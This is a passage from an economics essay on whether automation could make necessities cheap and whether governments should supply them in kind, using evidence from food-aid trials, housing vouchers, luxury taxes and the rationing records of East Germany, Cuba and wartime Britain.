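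Later research again found poorer shoppers at a disadvantage, but for a different reason. Alberto Cavallo and Oleksiy Kryvtsov studied food prices at 91 large retailers in ten countries between 2018 and 2024. During the surge in inflation after the pandemic, cheaper versions of a product rose in price faster than expensive ones, a pattern they called "cheapflation". Households that already bought the cheapest brand could not save money by switching to a cheaper one. Because this happened in a burst of inflation rather than as a slow trend, it does not confirm Jaravel's account of innovation. It does show that average inflation can understate how fast prices rise for poor people.

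Jaravel's finding supports the worry that companies would neglect the mass market if a few owners received most of the income. A cash guarantee would counter this by keeping a large market for ordinary goods. A government could do something similar by buying homes or meals in bulk. So whether automation makes necessities cheap depends partly on whether most people still have money to spend on them.

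### Indicators to watch

The following measures would be more useful than the general inflation rate, which would not settle the question because it combines televisions with rent and rich households with poor ones.

| Indicator | Result that would support the forecast of very cheap necessities | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price of a fixed list of necessities | Falls year after year, before any adjustment for quality | Rises with or faster than other prices |
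| Rent in growing cities, split into land and building | Both parts fall | Building gets cheaper and land absorbs the saving |
| Staff hours and fees for each child in day care | Both fall | Hours fall but fees do not |
| Household electricity prices near data centres | Return to the level elsewhere once new supply opens | Stay higher for many years |
| Inflation for the poorest and richest fifths of households | The poorest have the lower rate | The richest keep the lower rate |

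The first indicator matters most for a guarantee, and Britain already has most of the data for it from the Minimum Income Standard. But the Standard's panels keep revising their list of necessities, so researchers would need to price an old list alongside the new one each year. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether machines had made the same goods cheaper or people had come to expect more.

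## Whether to supply necessities in kind and tax luxuries

Even if machines made food and clothes very cheap, a government that guaranteed them would have to decide whether to deliver the goods or give people money to buy them, and whether to pay for this with a general tax or special taxes on luxuries. Economists usually favour cash and general taxes, since both leave people free to choose what they buy. Most of the exceptions they allow concern food, housing and care, and some of these matter more when incomes are very unequal.

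### The case for cash

Cash is at least as useful to a household as an in-kind transfer of the same value (goods, services or vouchers), because the household could use the cash to buy the same things. A food voucher should be worth the same as cash if it covers less than the household would spend on food anyway.

Suppose a household has 1,500 a month, spends 400 of it on food, and would spend a tenth of any extra money on food. With another 200 in cash, it would spend 420 on food and have 1,280 left for everything else. With a 200 food voucher instead, it would buy the same 420 of food, using the voucher and 220 of its own money, and would again have 1,280 left.

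*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) found that American food benefits (SNAP, formerly food stamps) raise food spending more than cash does, even though most recipient households spend more on food than they receive in benefits and so could treat the benefits like cash. The study followed nearly half a million regular customers of one grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. Each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, whether estimated from people joining the programme, people leaving it, or Congress's changes to the benefits in 2008 and 2009. To estimate the effect of cash, the study used swings in petrol prices, which left the same households with more or less money for other things. Food spending changed by 10 cents or less for each dollar.

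| | Before | 200 in cash | 200 voucher, in theory | 200 voucher, at the rate Hastings and Shapiro found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 400 | 420 | 420 | 500–520 |
| Everything else | 1,100 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,180–1,200 |

Households seem to think of the benefits as food money. They shopped less carefully for items the benefits covered, using fewer coupons and buying fewer store brands, but didn't do so for other items. Part of the extra spending may therefore have gone on more expensive food rather than more food. The data come from a single chain, and one study of the original food stamp programme found an effect of only 16 to 32 cents in extra food spending per dollar of benefits. But *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, an analysis of emergency benefits during the pandemic, again found about 50 cents.

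This is a reason to use vouchers only if a government should want people to buy more food than they would choose to. The economist Amy Finkelstein is working with two colleagues on some evidence that it should. Finkelstein (2025), *Redistribution*, a lecture at MIT, reports that emergency hospital visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20 to 30% after people received a cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, but did not rise after they received food benefits. However, people also collected more prescriptions for new illnesses after the cash arrived, which suggests that some had been going without medicine.

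The argument that vouchers act like cash also assumes that people have other money. Under high automation many might have none, and vouchers for necessities would not buy them a train ticket or a birthday present.

### Goods that people soon have enough of

Bertrand Russell thought a society could give away bread because people would not take much more of it. Farmelant's *Oskar Lange, Free Sharing, and the Coasean Logic of Socialized Consumption* summarises a similar argument that the Polish economist Oskar Lange developed in the 1930s. Lange's examples were salt, bread, heating fuel and soap. He added that people have to be fairly well off before they buy as much of these goods as they want. Taxes could pay for the free supply, but the state would still need to keep track of production costs.

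Economists can put a number on the waste:

waste = ½ × price × extra quantity taken

When a necessity is free, people take more of it than they would buy at full price. They value the first extra unit at almost the full price and the last at almost nothing. If the price equals the cost of production and demand rises steadily as the price falls, about half the cost of the extra units is wasted.

| | Units bought at a price of 2 | Units taken when free | Cost of free supply | Waste |
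|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 10 | 11 | 22 | 1 |
| Luxury | 10 | 30 | 60 | 20 |

Giving bread away wastes about 5% of its supply cost, compared with a third for the luxury. Charging also costs money, since someone has to run tills, send bills and pursue people who do not pay. If that costs more than 1 per household, giving the bread away is cheaper.

The economist Alec Nove and the Marxist writer Ernest Mandel argued in the 1980s about how far free provision could go. Nove thought an economy could never have enough of everything to make it all free, though he accepted that water in Scottish towns came close to being that abundant. Mandel (1986) replied in *In Defence of Socialist Planning* that Scottish water was free because households already used as much as they wanted, so meters and bills would cost more than the waste they prevented. He saw no reason why water should be the only such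 good, and pointed out that people in rich countries were eating less bread and fewer potatoes than before. He suggested that free distribution might one day cover 60 or 75% of all consumer goods and services.

Mandel also thought the simplest way to find out what people needed was to ask them. Nove answered in *Markets and Socialism* that asking does not show how strongly people want things, and that their requests would add up to more than the economy could make. He also asked who would choose the cheaper cuts of meat if every cut was free. Nove drew on the Soviet record, which Mandel blamed largely on the country's backwardness, isolation and bureaucratic mismanagement in *The Myth of Market Socialism*.

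Nove's argument about variety is stronger than Mandel's. People may soon have enough bread, but they still want better bread, and rich families spend more on food than poor ones even when they eat no more of it. Mandel is right that demand for plain versions of a few goods can be satisfied, and a guarantee of necessities would consist mostly of those goods.

Automation would strengthen Mandel's case. If machines cut the cost of the luxury from 2 to 0.2, and demand keeps rising at the same rate as the price falls, people would buy 28 units at the new price and still take 30 if it were free. The waste from giving it away would be half of 0.2 times 2, or 0.2, down from 20. A tenfold fall in cost reduces the waste a hundredfold, because the price and the extra quantity both shrink. Machines would make charging cheaper too, but its cost would also have to fall a hundredfold to match. This does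 not apply to goods that stay expensive because of land, or to positional goods, which run out before everyone who wants one has it.

### Offering help that only the needy want

Governments often cannot tell who is poor, because people can hide income. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) showed that providing goods in kind can discourage this cheating if the intended recipients want those goods more than people who hide income do.

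In one example, the state pays $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000. Honest recipients spend $2,000 of their $6,000 on low-quality housing. Cheats with $9,000 of hidden income spend $4,000 on better housing. If the state instead provides $3,000 in cash and a low-quality home worth $2,000, honest recipients lose nothing, since they would have rented such a home anyway. The cheats get a home they do not want, so cheating pays less. The state can therefore be more generous without attracting more cheats.

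Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that goods given in kind should be slightly worse than recipients would choose, because this harms honest recipients only a little but discourages cheats considerably. In-kind help has no advantage over cash, however, if people with the same income always want the same things.

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate applied a similar idea in 1991 to services open to everybody. A free service of moderate quality redistributes money without a means test if the rich pay their taxes but buy something better privately. Suppose 100 people each pay 500 in tax for a service that costs 1,000 per user, and the richer 50 do not use it. The other 50 each pay 500 for a service that costs 1,000.

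This reasoning conflicts with the aims of universal basic services, whose supporters want public provision to be good enough for everyone. The poor gain more money per head when a service is plain enough that the rich avoid it, but they also get a plainer service. Deterring cheats would matter less under a universal guarantee, because everyone would qualify, but it would still matter for help that only some people need, such as care.

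The best evidence on care comes from an American trial in the late 1990s, which Ethan Lieber and Lee Lockwood analysed in 2019 and Finkelstein describes. It covered home care in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The trial randomly assigned people to receive either care or an allowance nearly as flexible as cash. Those offered care used about 14 hours a week and those given the allowance about 7, which means that many people used care they would not have paid for.

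But the free care also reached the people who needed the most care. In Arkansas, the top 5% of users received care worth an average of $843 a week. The allowance was about the same for light and heavy users, even though assessors had based it on individual medical examinations. Lieber and Lockwood concluded that, under a wide range of assumptions, the better targeting was worth more than the waste.

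### Rationing when incomes are very unequal

In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices and rationing as ways to get a scarce good to the people who need it most. He found that prices work better when needs differ a lot and incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing works better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

Suppose two people have 12 units of heating fuel between them, and the best division leaves both equally short of what they need. If they have the same income but one needs 16 units and the other 8, a market produces the best division, because the colder person will pay more. If both need 12 units but one is rich enough to pay three times as much as the other when equally short, the rich person ends up a third as short as the poor one.

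| | Best division | Market | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same incomes, needs of 16 and 8 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| Unequal incomes, both need 12 | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

Economists usually reply that the government should make incomes more equal and then let people trade. That would be better if governments could do it, so Weitzman's argument matters most where they can't or won't. Under high automation, a few owners of capital might outbid everyone else for anything scarce.

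The example leaves out two drawbacks of rationing. It works only if people cannot sell their rations, which requires monitoring. It may also reduce supply, because producers who cannot charge more in a shortage have less reason to produce more. Rationing therefore suits homes on scarce city land better than food, since robots and farmers could grow more food.

### Food in Mexico, India and Indonesia

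Cash may also buy less than expected if shops raise prices when customers have more to spend. Delivering food adds to the supply, which should lower prices. *Pecuniary Redistribution through In-Kind Programs* explains that this moves money from sellers to buyers as long as sellers need a higher price to supply more.

Mexico's government tested food aid against cash in poor rural villages from late 2003. It randomly chose 208 villages and sent monthly boxes of food, such as beans, rice, oil and powdered milk, to half of them. It gave a quarter of the villages 150 pesos (about $15) a month per household in cash, and the remaining quarter nothing. In the villages that received aid, almost nine in ten households got it.

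Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, had usable data for 194 of the villages. The boxes reduced the price of the foods they contained by about 4%, while the cash barely raised prices. The difference was still there up to 22 months after the programme began. It came almost entirely from the poorer, smaller and more remote villages, where few shops competed for customers. In those villages, the lower prices gave consumers an extra benefit worth 14% of the transfer's value, although this estimate is imprecise and local farmers lost out.

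The box of food would have cost 206 pesos in village shops, but households resold some of it and ate more of some foods than they would have bought. Cunha and colleagues estimate that it was worth about 146 pesos to them, nearly the same as the cash. The government spent about 180 pesos on each box, 150 to buy the food wholesale and 30 to distribute it, and about 170 on each cash transfer, including 20 for distribution. Cash was therefore slightly better value in most villages, though food was probably better in the most isolated ones.

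*Testing Paternalism* (Cunha 2012), a companion study of the same trial, found that the box did not distort total food consumption, unlike the American food benefits. One reason may be that these households were so poor that they spent about two-thirds of the cash on food anyway.

Delivering food also protects people when prices rise. India's Public Distribution System provides food to nearly a billion people. Finkelstein reports a study that found that when the market price of rice was 10% higher, the share of households eating enough calories was 1.3 percentage points lower. Expanding the system weakened this link. Cash payments that rose with local prices would in principle work better, but governments rarely know local prices quickly enough. Automatic price records from shops could give them this information sooner.

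If officials divert help, whether it arrives matters more than its form. In Indonesia, the government randomised when 105 districts switched from deliveries of rice to electronic vouchers for rice and eggs. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found that the intended households received 46% more help in the voucher districts, because local officials found vouchers harder to share out against the rules. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by 20%. The rice was also of better quality, and people ate more eggs. The trial compared two kinds of in-kind help, so it does not show that vouchers are better than cash.

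### Whether landlords would take the money

Building homes takes longer than restocking rice, so cash payments are most likely to end up with sellers through higher rents. Recent guaranteed-income trials cannot test this because they pay too few people in any one city to affect its rents. The trials do suggest that larger payments help people move and pay for their own housing, according to a review by University of Chicago Urban Labs.

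The closest evidence comes from American housing vouchers, which people can spend only on housing. A voucher holder pays a fixed fraction of income in rent, and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling. *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* found that raising the ceiling across a whole metropolitan area mostly raised the rents landlords received and improved the homes very little. When the government instead tied the ceiling to rents in each neighbourhood, tenants moved to safer and less poor areas.

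In France, the economist Gabrielle Fack found in 2006 that new claimants' rents rose by about 78 cents for each extra euro of housing benefit. But when the American government offered housing allowances to all eligible households in the areas around Green Bay and South Bend in the 1970s, rents hardly moved. Neither place was short of homes, and many eligible households did not take part.

Plain cash would probably raise rents less than American vouchers do. A voucher holder has little reason to look for a cheaper flat because the government keeps the saving, whereas someone with cash keeps all of it. Some housing agencies are considering paying tenants directly for similar reasons. Pish (2025), in *Research Provides Considerations for Direct Rental Assistance Program Design*, reports that landlords would probably prefer these tenants to those with no assistance, but some would miss the reliability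 of government payments.

If the problem is a shortage of homes, the state can build more. Finkelstein cites a study that found that demolishing public housing raised nearby house prices, so building it may well lower them. She also quotes the sociologist Matthew Desmond's claim that American estate agents lobbied for vouchers instead of public housing because they feared public housing would reduce rents.

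### When taxes on luxuries are pointless

Taxing luxuries to pay for necessities seems fair, and economists expected it to be efficient until Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published a theorem in 1976. It says that a government which can tax earnings at whatever rates it likes gains nothing from taxing some goods more heavily than others, provided that:

- people differ only in how much they can earn per hour
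- everyone has the same tastes
- the goods people prefer, given what they have to spend, do not depend on how much they work.

The theorem also assumes that nobody's purchases harm anyone else. To see the reasoning behind the theorem, suppose that people who earn 100,000 buy a luxury for 10,000 and people who earn 30,000 do not. A 20% tax on the luxury takes 2,000 from each high earner. The government could instead take 2,000 more in income tax from people earning 100,000. Either way, the better-paid job comes with an extra 2,000 in tax, so the incentive to work is the same. But the luxury tax also leads some people to avoid it by buying something they like less, which leaves them worse off and raises no revenue from them.

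If high earners worked less so as to pay only as much tax as a low earner, they would also spend like low earners. The tax office would then learn nothing from their purchases that it didn't already know from their income.

The theorem also applies to subsidies on necessities. In Ernst Engel's Belgian budgets, comfortable families spent about 760 francs a year on food, and families on relief spent 460. A 10% subsidy would have been worth 76 francs to the comfortable family and 46 to the poor one. A government could have helped the poor family more by splitting the same total equally between the two families in cash.

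The conditions do not hold exactly. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2002 that a luxury tax can help if people who can earn more like a good more than others do even at the same income, because buying it is then a sign of earning ability. Some goods also go with work and others with leisure, so it can make sense to subsidise child care and tax ski holidays. These arguments support particular taxes and subsidies, but not a high rate on everything that lawmakers consider a luxury.

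### When income comes from capital

The assumption that people differ only in earning power is badly wrong for an economy in which most income comes from capital. Suppose two people both earn a salary of 40,000, but one has also inherited shares that rose in value by a million this year. She sells none of them, borrows against them and spends 400,000 on a yacht. An income tax that counts gains only on sale would charge them both the same, but a tax on yachts would make her pay more. Helmuth Cremer, Pierre Pestieau and Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 2001 that taxing goods at different rates can be useful when people inherit different amounts that the state can't observe.

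In most cases, a tax on all spending is still better than a luxury tax. If she spends the 400,000, half of it on a yacht, a 25% yacht tax raises 50,000. A 25% tax on all spending would raise 100,000 and wouldn't encourage her to buy a racehorse instead. The person who lives on a salary would also pay the general tax, up to 10,000 a year, but the government could return the money as an equal payment to everyone. Neither tax applies to profits that owners reinvest, which is why Korinek and Lockwood would eventually tax AI capital itself.

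High automation would also remove much of the problem that the theorem addresses, which is that taxes on earnings may discourage work. That would matter much less if machines did most of the work. Governments would worry instead about discouraging people from building machines, and taxing luxuries would not help much with that.

Positional goods are a better argument for luxury taxes, because buying them does affect other people. If ten families each spend 50,000 on weddings to outdo one another, and a tax leads them all to spend half as much, their weddings still rank the same and each family has money left over. Such spending would probably take a larger share of income as machines made other things cheaper.

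As with India's 40% rate, it is hard to identify which goods to tax, and people can switch to untaxed ones. In 1991 the United States introduced a 10% tax on the part of the price above $30,000 for cars and $100,000 for boats. Boat builders blamed it for lost sales, although there was also a recession, and Congress repealed most of it in 1993. Taxing the land with the best views would avoid these problems.

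### Food, housing and care

Cash looks like the better choice for food wherever several shops compete, as they do in most towns. To check this under automation, a government could repeat the Mexican trial in places where one automated chain supplies almost everyone, giving some districts money and others staples. If prices in the cash districts rose by more than the cost of delivering the food, delivery would be worth it. Officials would also need to measure how much people took when staples were free and how much they threw away or resold, since the case for free bread depends on little being wasted or resold.

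Whether cash is enough for housing depends on how many homes builders add when tenants have more money, which will differ between cities. The most useful trial would give cash to all the tenants in some towns, spend the same amount on new homes in others, and compare rents for similar homes over about ten years. Most trials are much shorter, but a shorter one would miss most of the building. Cash may be enough where planning rules allow plenty of new homes. Elsewhere, landlords could take much of it by raising rents, and the government would do better to build homes or change the rules.

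Care differs from both because people need such different amounts of it. If assessors could predict how much care each person needed, giving them the money to buy it would be better than giving them free hours, since they could spend it on a relative's help or a better wheelchair. The Arkansas allowances suggest that assessors were bad at this in the 1990s. A new trial could give some people free care and others an allowance based on much better medical data, then compare how the sickest in each group fared. If machines did most of the work, unnecessary care would cost much less and free provision would be easier to defend, but someone would still have to decide who got care from another person, and how much.

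## Countries that made necessities cheap and luxuries dear

No country has run the two separate economies that Popper-Lynkeus planned, but East Germany, Cuba and wartime Britain came fairly close. Each government supplied basic goods cheaply, often in fixed rations, and let people buy better goods at high prices. All three were short of goods, and a highly automated economy might not be, so their experience is only a partial guide.

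### East Germany's fixed prices

East Germany, the communist state that existed from 1949 to 1990, held the prices of basic goods almost constant for decades. In the 1980s a bread roll cost 5 pfennigs, a tram ride in East Berlin cost 20 pfennigs, and rent was about one mark per square metre a month. Luxuries were expensive. Coffee cost about 70 marks a kilo, a small fridge 1,425 marks and a colour television 4,900. The average household of workers and employees had 1,946 marks a month after tax in 1988, according to Neues Deutschland's *The Collapse of the GDR Economy* (1990). Rent on a 60-square-metre flat would have taken about 3% of that, while the television would have cost two and a half months' income.

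The state paid the difference between the fixed prices and the cost of the goods. The amounts below, in billions of marks, come from *Zuwendungen für die Bevölkerung aus Mitteln des Staatshaushalts* (1989) in the official yearbook, Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR.

| State spending | 1971 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding down prices and fares | 8.5 | 16.9 | 49.8 |
| of which food | 5.5 | 7.8 | 31.9 |
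| of which passenger fares | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Housing | 2.1 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

The state budget in 1988 was roughly 270 billion marks, so price subsidies took up about 18% of it and housing another 6%. The price subsidies came to about 250 marks a month for each of the country's 16.7 million people, when the average net income per person was 696 marks. Part of the jump after 1980 came from a 1984 reform, when the state began paying farms more but left shop prices unchanged.

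Buyers got the subsidy whatever they did with the goods. Some people fed bread to their pigs and rabbits because it was cheaper than animal feed. The state also paid gardeners more for some produce than its own shops charged, so people could buy it in a shop and sell it back at a profit. In April 1988, Gerhard Schürer, who ran the State Planning Commission, asked the party leader Erich Honecker for a change of course (Schürer, 1988, *Schreiben Gerhard Schürers an Erich Honecker mit Überlegungen zum Volkswirtschaftsplan 1989*). Ten days before the Berlin Wall opened, Schürer, Beil and colleagues urged the new leadership to end all subsidies that led to waste and speculation, in a secret report titled *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlussfolgerungen* (1989).

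They also reported that since 1970 the government had built or modernised more than 3 million flats, enough for over half the population. But it had concentrated its money on these and put off urgent repairs elsewhere, and thousands of flats in places such as Leipzig and Görlitz were no longer fit to live in. Low rents made the problem worse, because the owner of an old building could not pay for a new roof out of a mark per square metre.

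From the early 1960s, East German state shops called Exquisit sold better clothes and shoes at high prices. Delikat shops, which spread in the late 1970s, sold better food at high prices. A third chain, Intershop, sold Western goods for Western money, which East Germans could legally hold from 1974.

The expensive shops were partly meant to absorb money that people could not otherwise spend, but they did not absorb enough. Between 1986 and 1989 money incomes grew by 4.3% a year and the supply of consumer goods by 4.0%. Savings rose from 136 billion marks in 1985 to 175 billion in 1989, which Schürer and colleagues attributed partly to unmet demand for cars and hi-fi systems. Customers also resented finding the better versions of ordinary goods in Delikat, because this amounted to a price rise, and officially prices did not rise.

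### Cuba's ration book and its dollar shops

Cuba created its ration book in 1962, after the United States, its main supplier until then, broke off trade. Every household had one, and until about five years ago people used it to buy rice, beans, chicken, eggs, milk, sugar, oil and cooking gas at subsidised prices (Pradas, 2026, *Cuba limita racionada y subsidiada libreta de alimentos a los más vulnerables*).

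After the Soviet Union, Cuba's patron, collapsed, the division between cheap and expensive goods in Cuba became a division between currencies. In 1993 the government made it legal to hold dollars, and state shops sold imported goods for dollars. From 1994 it also issued a convertible peso, worth one dollar, but continued to pay state employees in ordinary pesos. For most people, one convertible peso cost about 24 ordinary pesos. A doctor earning 600 ordinary pesos a month therefore earned the equivalent of 25 dollars, and a hotel porter could earn more from tips alone, at a dollar a day. People who received money from relatives abroad did better still.

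In January 2021 Cuba abolished the convertible peso, its second currency, and set a single official rate of 24 pesos to the dollar. But it kept the state shops that accepted only foreign currency, which had opened in 2019 to sell household appliances and begun selling food in 2020, so people without foreign currency still had to shop elsewhere. Prices rose sharply, and by late 2025 a dollar cost more than 400 pesos on the informal market.

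Meanwhile the ration shrank. Carlos Garrido, a 63-year-old builder in Havana, told Pradas in November 2026 that he had received no rice for months and no chicken since 2025. In June 2026 President Miguel Díaz-Canel confirmed the end of the universal ration, according to Diario de Cuba's *Fin de la libreta de racionamiento universal* (2026). Only pensioners, families with chronically ill children and other vulnerable people would continue to receive it, a change that Morales (2026) describes in *Díaz-Canel Limits Basic Food Rations to Retirees and Vulnerable Groups* as the largest cut since 1962. The government chose 1,913 of the country's 12,000 ration shops to serve them.

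In October Cuba's prime minister promised about 880,000 people a monthly ration of five pounds of rice, one of sugar and one of grains (Ramos 2026, *Cuban Government Pledges Monthly Food Rations to Over 880,000 Vulnerable Citizens*). That is about 380 calories a day, less than a fifth of what an adult needs, for fewer than one Cuban in ten. The new rules also gave people a reason to lie. One mother of three told Pradas that her family could not afford to eat, so she had claimed to be raising her children alone when she lived with her husband.

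### Rations, Utility and Purchase Tax in Britain

Britain rationed food from January 1940 to 1954. The government limited foods such as meat, fats and sugar and controlled their prices. During the war it did not limit bread, flour, potatoes or oatmeal, staples that people soon have enough of. The figures below are 1944 averages from the National Food Survey Committee's *Studies in Urban Household Diets 1944-49* (1956).

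| Per person | Working-class households | Middle-class households |
|---|---|---|
| Calories per day | 2,387 | 2,403 |
| Meat, ounces per week | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| Milk, pints per week | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Potatoes, ounces per week | 71.3 | 58.6 |
| Fruit, ounces per week | 14.0 | 22.4 |

Middle-class and working-class households ate nearly the same amount of meat, which was mostly rationed. The gap was widest for fruit, which was largely unrationed, and families in the worst housing ate only 7.3 ounces of it a week. Gardens explain some of the difference, since 71% of middle-class households had one, compared with 43% of working-class households.

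The Committee thought the working-class diet was probably better in 1944 than at any time before the war, though "somewhat dull". Rationing was one reason, but wage rates had also risen by 40 to 50% since the war began, unemployment had almost disappeared, and the official index of food prices had risen by only 21% since 1937. Not everyone had as much as they wanted. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, a medical study, cites an estimate that adults ate 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953 and about 80 grams after sugar rationing ended that September.

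Clothes rationing, which began in June 1941, limited how many clothes people could buy but not how much they could spend on them. The Chancellor, Sir Kingsley Wood, gave this as his reason for continuing to tax clothes, according to Hansard (1941), the official record of Parliament. A rich woman and a poor one could use the same number of coupons on a coat, but the rich woman could buy one that lasted twice as long.

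The Utility scheme reduced this advantage. The government set standards for plain, sound cloth, clothes and later furniture, and controlled their prices. According to *Rationed Fashion*, clothing firms that devoted at least 75% of their production to Utility goods received most of the cloth for civilian clothes, and their women workers were exempt from conscription. In 1942 Wood freed Utility clothes and furniture from Purchase Tax, a tax on consumer goods. In 1943 he added bed linen, towels and mattresses (Hansard, 1943). The clothing scheme lasted until 1952 (McConnell, 2025).

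Wood taxed luxuries more heavily over the same period. The rate on goods such as jewellery, silk dresses and fur coats rose from 33⅓% to 66⅔% in 1942 and to 100% in April 1943, according to Hansard's *Luxury goods* (1943). Wood expected the last increase to raise about £6 million a year, enough to cover the new exemptions for Utility goods such as mattresses.

Evasion was common. By 1941 the government had won 22,356 convictions for rationing or price-control offences, according to the Ministry of Food's *Food Facts No. 53 Black sheep* (1941). But Roodhouse argues in *Black Market Britain* that evasion did not undermine the controls. People decided for themselves which rules were fair. Many saw nothing wrong with swapping spare coupons, which was illegal, but condemned anyone who made money from stolen goods, according to the London Review of Books' review of the book, *Black Market Britain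 1939-55*. The authorities also prosecuted famous people, including the songwriter Ivor Novello, who was jailed for misusing petrol.

The rich could still eat in expensive restaurants without giving up coupons, which caused resentment. A *Daily Mirror* columnist campaigned against the practice in 1941. The government let the restaurants stay open, but works canteens and state-run British Restaurants also offered everyone else cheap meals without coupons.

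### Which failures came from the division

The three cases differ most in who could buy luxuries and in how much of everything there was.

| | East Germany | Cuba | Wartime Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of basic goods | Enough food, many decaying flats | A small and irregular ration | A dull but adequate diet, plain clothes built to a standard |
| Main shortages | Cars, electronics, small household items | Almost everything by 2026 | Meat, sugar, imported fruit, cloth |
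| Illegal or improper trade | Resale of subsidised goods | Resale of state goods, false claims of need | Under-the-counter sales and coupon swapping, within limits |
| Who people resented | Holders of Western money | Holders of dollars | Diners in expensive restaurants |

Some of these failures came from having separate cheap and expensive tiers. Selling a good at two prices encourages resale. In the late 1980s East Germans paid 1.70 marks for 50 kilos of coal briquettes on the ration and 3.66 marks off it, so a household that used less than its allowance could sell the rest to a neighbour and both would gain. Goods and effort also tend to shift to the expensive tier, as they did with Delikat. Britain limited this by rewarding firms for making the cheap goods.

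Some countries also chose to charge for luxuries in foreign money. Intershops and Cuba's dollar shops served people who had relatives abroad, whatever their work, or who had jobs near tourists. Britain sold fur coats for pounds, so anyone who had saved enough and had the coupons could buy one.

Other failures would probably have happened without the division between necessities and luxuries. Schürer and colleagues put East Germany's labour productivity 40% below West Germany's, and blamed the lack of small everyday goods on a planning system that made no use of market prices. They also reported that hard-currency foreign debt had grown from 2 billion to 49 billion marks since 1970, though West Germany's central bank later calculated that net debt was only about 20 billion. Subsidies added to the debt, because state transfers to the population grew by about 7% a year from 1986 to 1988 while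 national income grew by less than 4%. But Hungary, which freed many prices from 1968, owed even more per head by the end of the 1980s, so fixed prices cannot be the main cause. *The Road to “Socialist Commodity Production”*, from IF DDR, a research institute sympathetic to East Germany, stresses that the country also began with heavy war damage and paid large reparations to the Soviet Union.

Cuba is the hardest case to untangle because the American embargo, the loss of Soviet aid, central planning and the 2021 reform all reduced what the state could put in its shops. In 2026 an American oil blockade and new financial sanctions reduced it further. *From Raúl Castro to Miguel Díaz-Canel* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government had also planned for years to phase out the ration. The ration book shared out whatever food there was, so it probably did not cause most of the shortage. In Britain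 the war caused the shortages, and the government responded with rationing.

### What would carry over to abundant machines

Waste and speculation like East Germany's should mostly disappear for goods that machines can make cheaply. Suppose a loaf costs 3 marks to produce and the state sells it for 1. The state loses 2 marks on every loaf, including those that people feed to pigs. If machines cut the cost to 1 mark, the price can stay the same without a subsidy, and nobody can profit by selling the loaf back. Queues and unspendable savings should also disappear, at least for ordinary goods such as televisions.

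The same reasoning does not apply to homes on scarce land. A city-centre flat rented at one mark per square metre would still be worth far more to someone else, so the tenant would have a reason to sublet it illegally. Robots could make repairs cheap, but someone would still have to order and pay for them, and a government that holds rents near zero has to fund them separately or let the buildings decay.

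Quality would probably also still drift towards paying customers. If firms earned their profits on luxuries, they would use their best designs and newest machines for them, and the guaranteed goods would fall behind. A modified version of Britain's wartime policy, which rewarded firms with scarce cloth and workers, could counter this. A government with abundant machines could instead reserve land, electricity or computing power for firms that devoted a set share of their output to basic goods.

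Resentment like that over Intershops and dollar shops could recur under automation. If machines did most of the work, the buyers of luxuries might be people who had inherited shares or happened to hold one of the few remaining jobs, and others could see that as no fairer than getting money from an aunt in Hamburg or Miami. The British example suggests that people tolerate some privilege if they have a decent equivalent of their own. But the British were also at war and expected the controls to end, so their patience is weak evidence that people would accept a permanent arrangement.

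Cuba's experience matters most for countries that would not own the machines producing their necessities. Cuba's ration depended on imported food and fuel, which a foreign government could cut off. A country that grew its food with robots and AI systems run from abroad could lose its guarantee of necessities in the same way, however productive the machines were.

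## Whether people would work for luxuries and find work to do

Popper-Lynkeus and Russell proposed that a country guarantee necessities and let people earn their luxuries. This would work only if people kept taking jobs when they no longer needed the income to live, and if customers or employers still wanted to pay people to do the work. Russell thought the wish for luxuries would be enough to keep people working, based on a few people with small private incomes. Economists have since tested this by giving cash to thousands of people. There is much less evidence on whether anyone would pay for human work under high automation.

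### One worker's budget

Suppose a worker earns 12.50 an hour, so a full-time month of 160 hours pays 2,000. The table compares her monthly income before tax under three arrangements. In the last column, the government pays her 600 if she earns nothing and takes back 50 for every 100 she earns.

| Hours worked in the month | No guarantee | 600 unconditionally | 600, withdrawn as she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
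| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 160 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 2,000 |

With the unconditional payment, an hour of work still adds 12.50 to her income. But she is richer, so what she could buy with the last hour's pay matters less to her, and she may prefer the free time. Economists call this an income effect. She could work 48 fewer hours a month and still have 2,000, keep her hours and spend another 600 on luxuries, or choose something in between.

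Withdrawing the help as she earns also makes each hour of work less rewarding, which economists call a substitution effect. Her first 80 hours now add only 500 to her income, or 6.25 an hour. Withdrawal rates like this are common. In 2017 Finland cut unemployment benefit by 50 cents for each euro someone earned above €300 a month, and housing benefit could fall as well.

The table makes the unconditional payment look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the taxes needed to raise the 600. If the government taxed wages at one-third, the worker would keep about 8.33 an hour and the substitution effect would return. A tax on the owners of machines would not reduce her hourly pay. High automation might therefore make it possible to fund a guarantee that discourages work only by making workers richer.

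### What the cash trials found

The largest careful test of the income effect is an American trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch and partly funded by Sam Altman (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). The researchers randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%.

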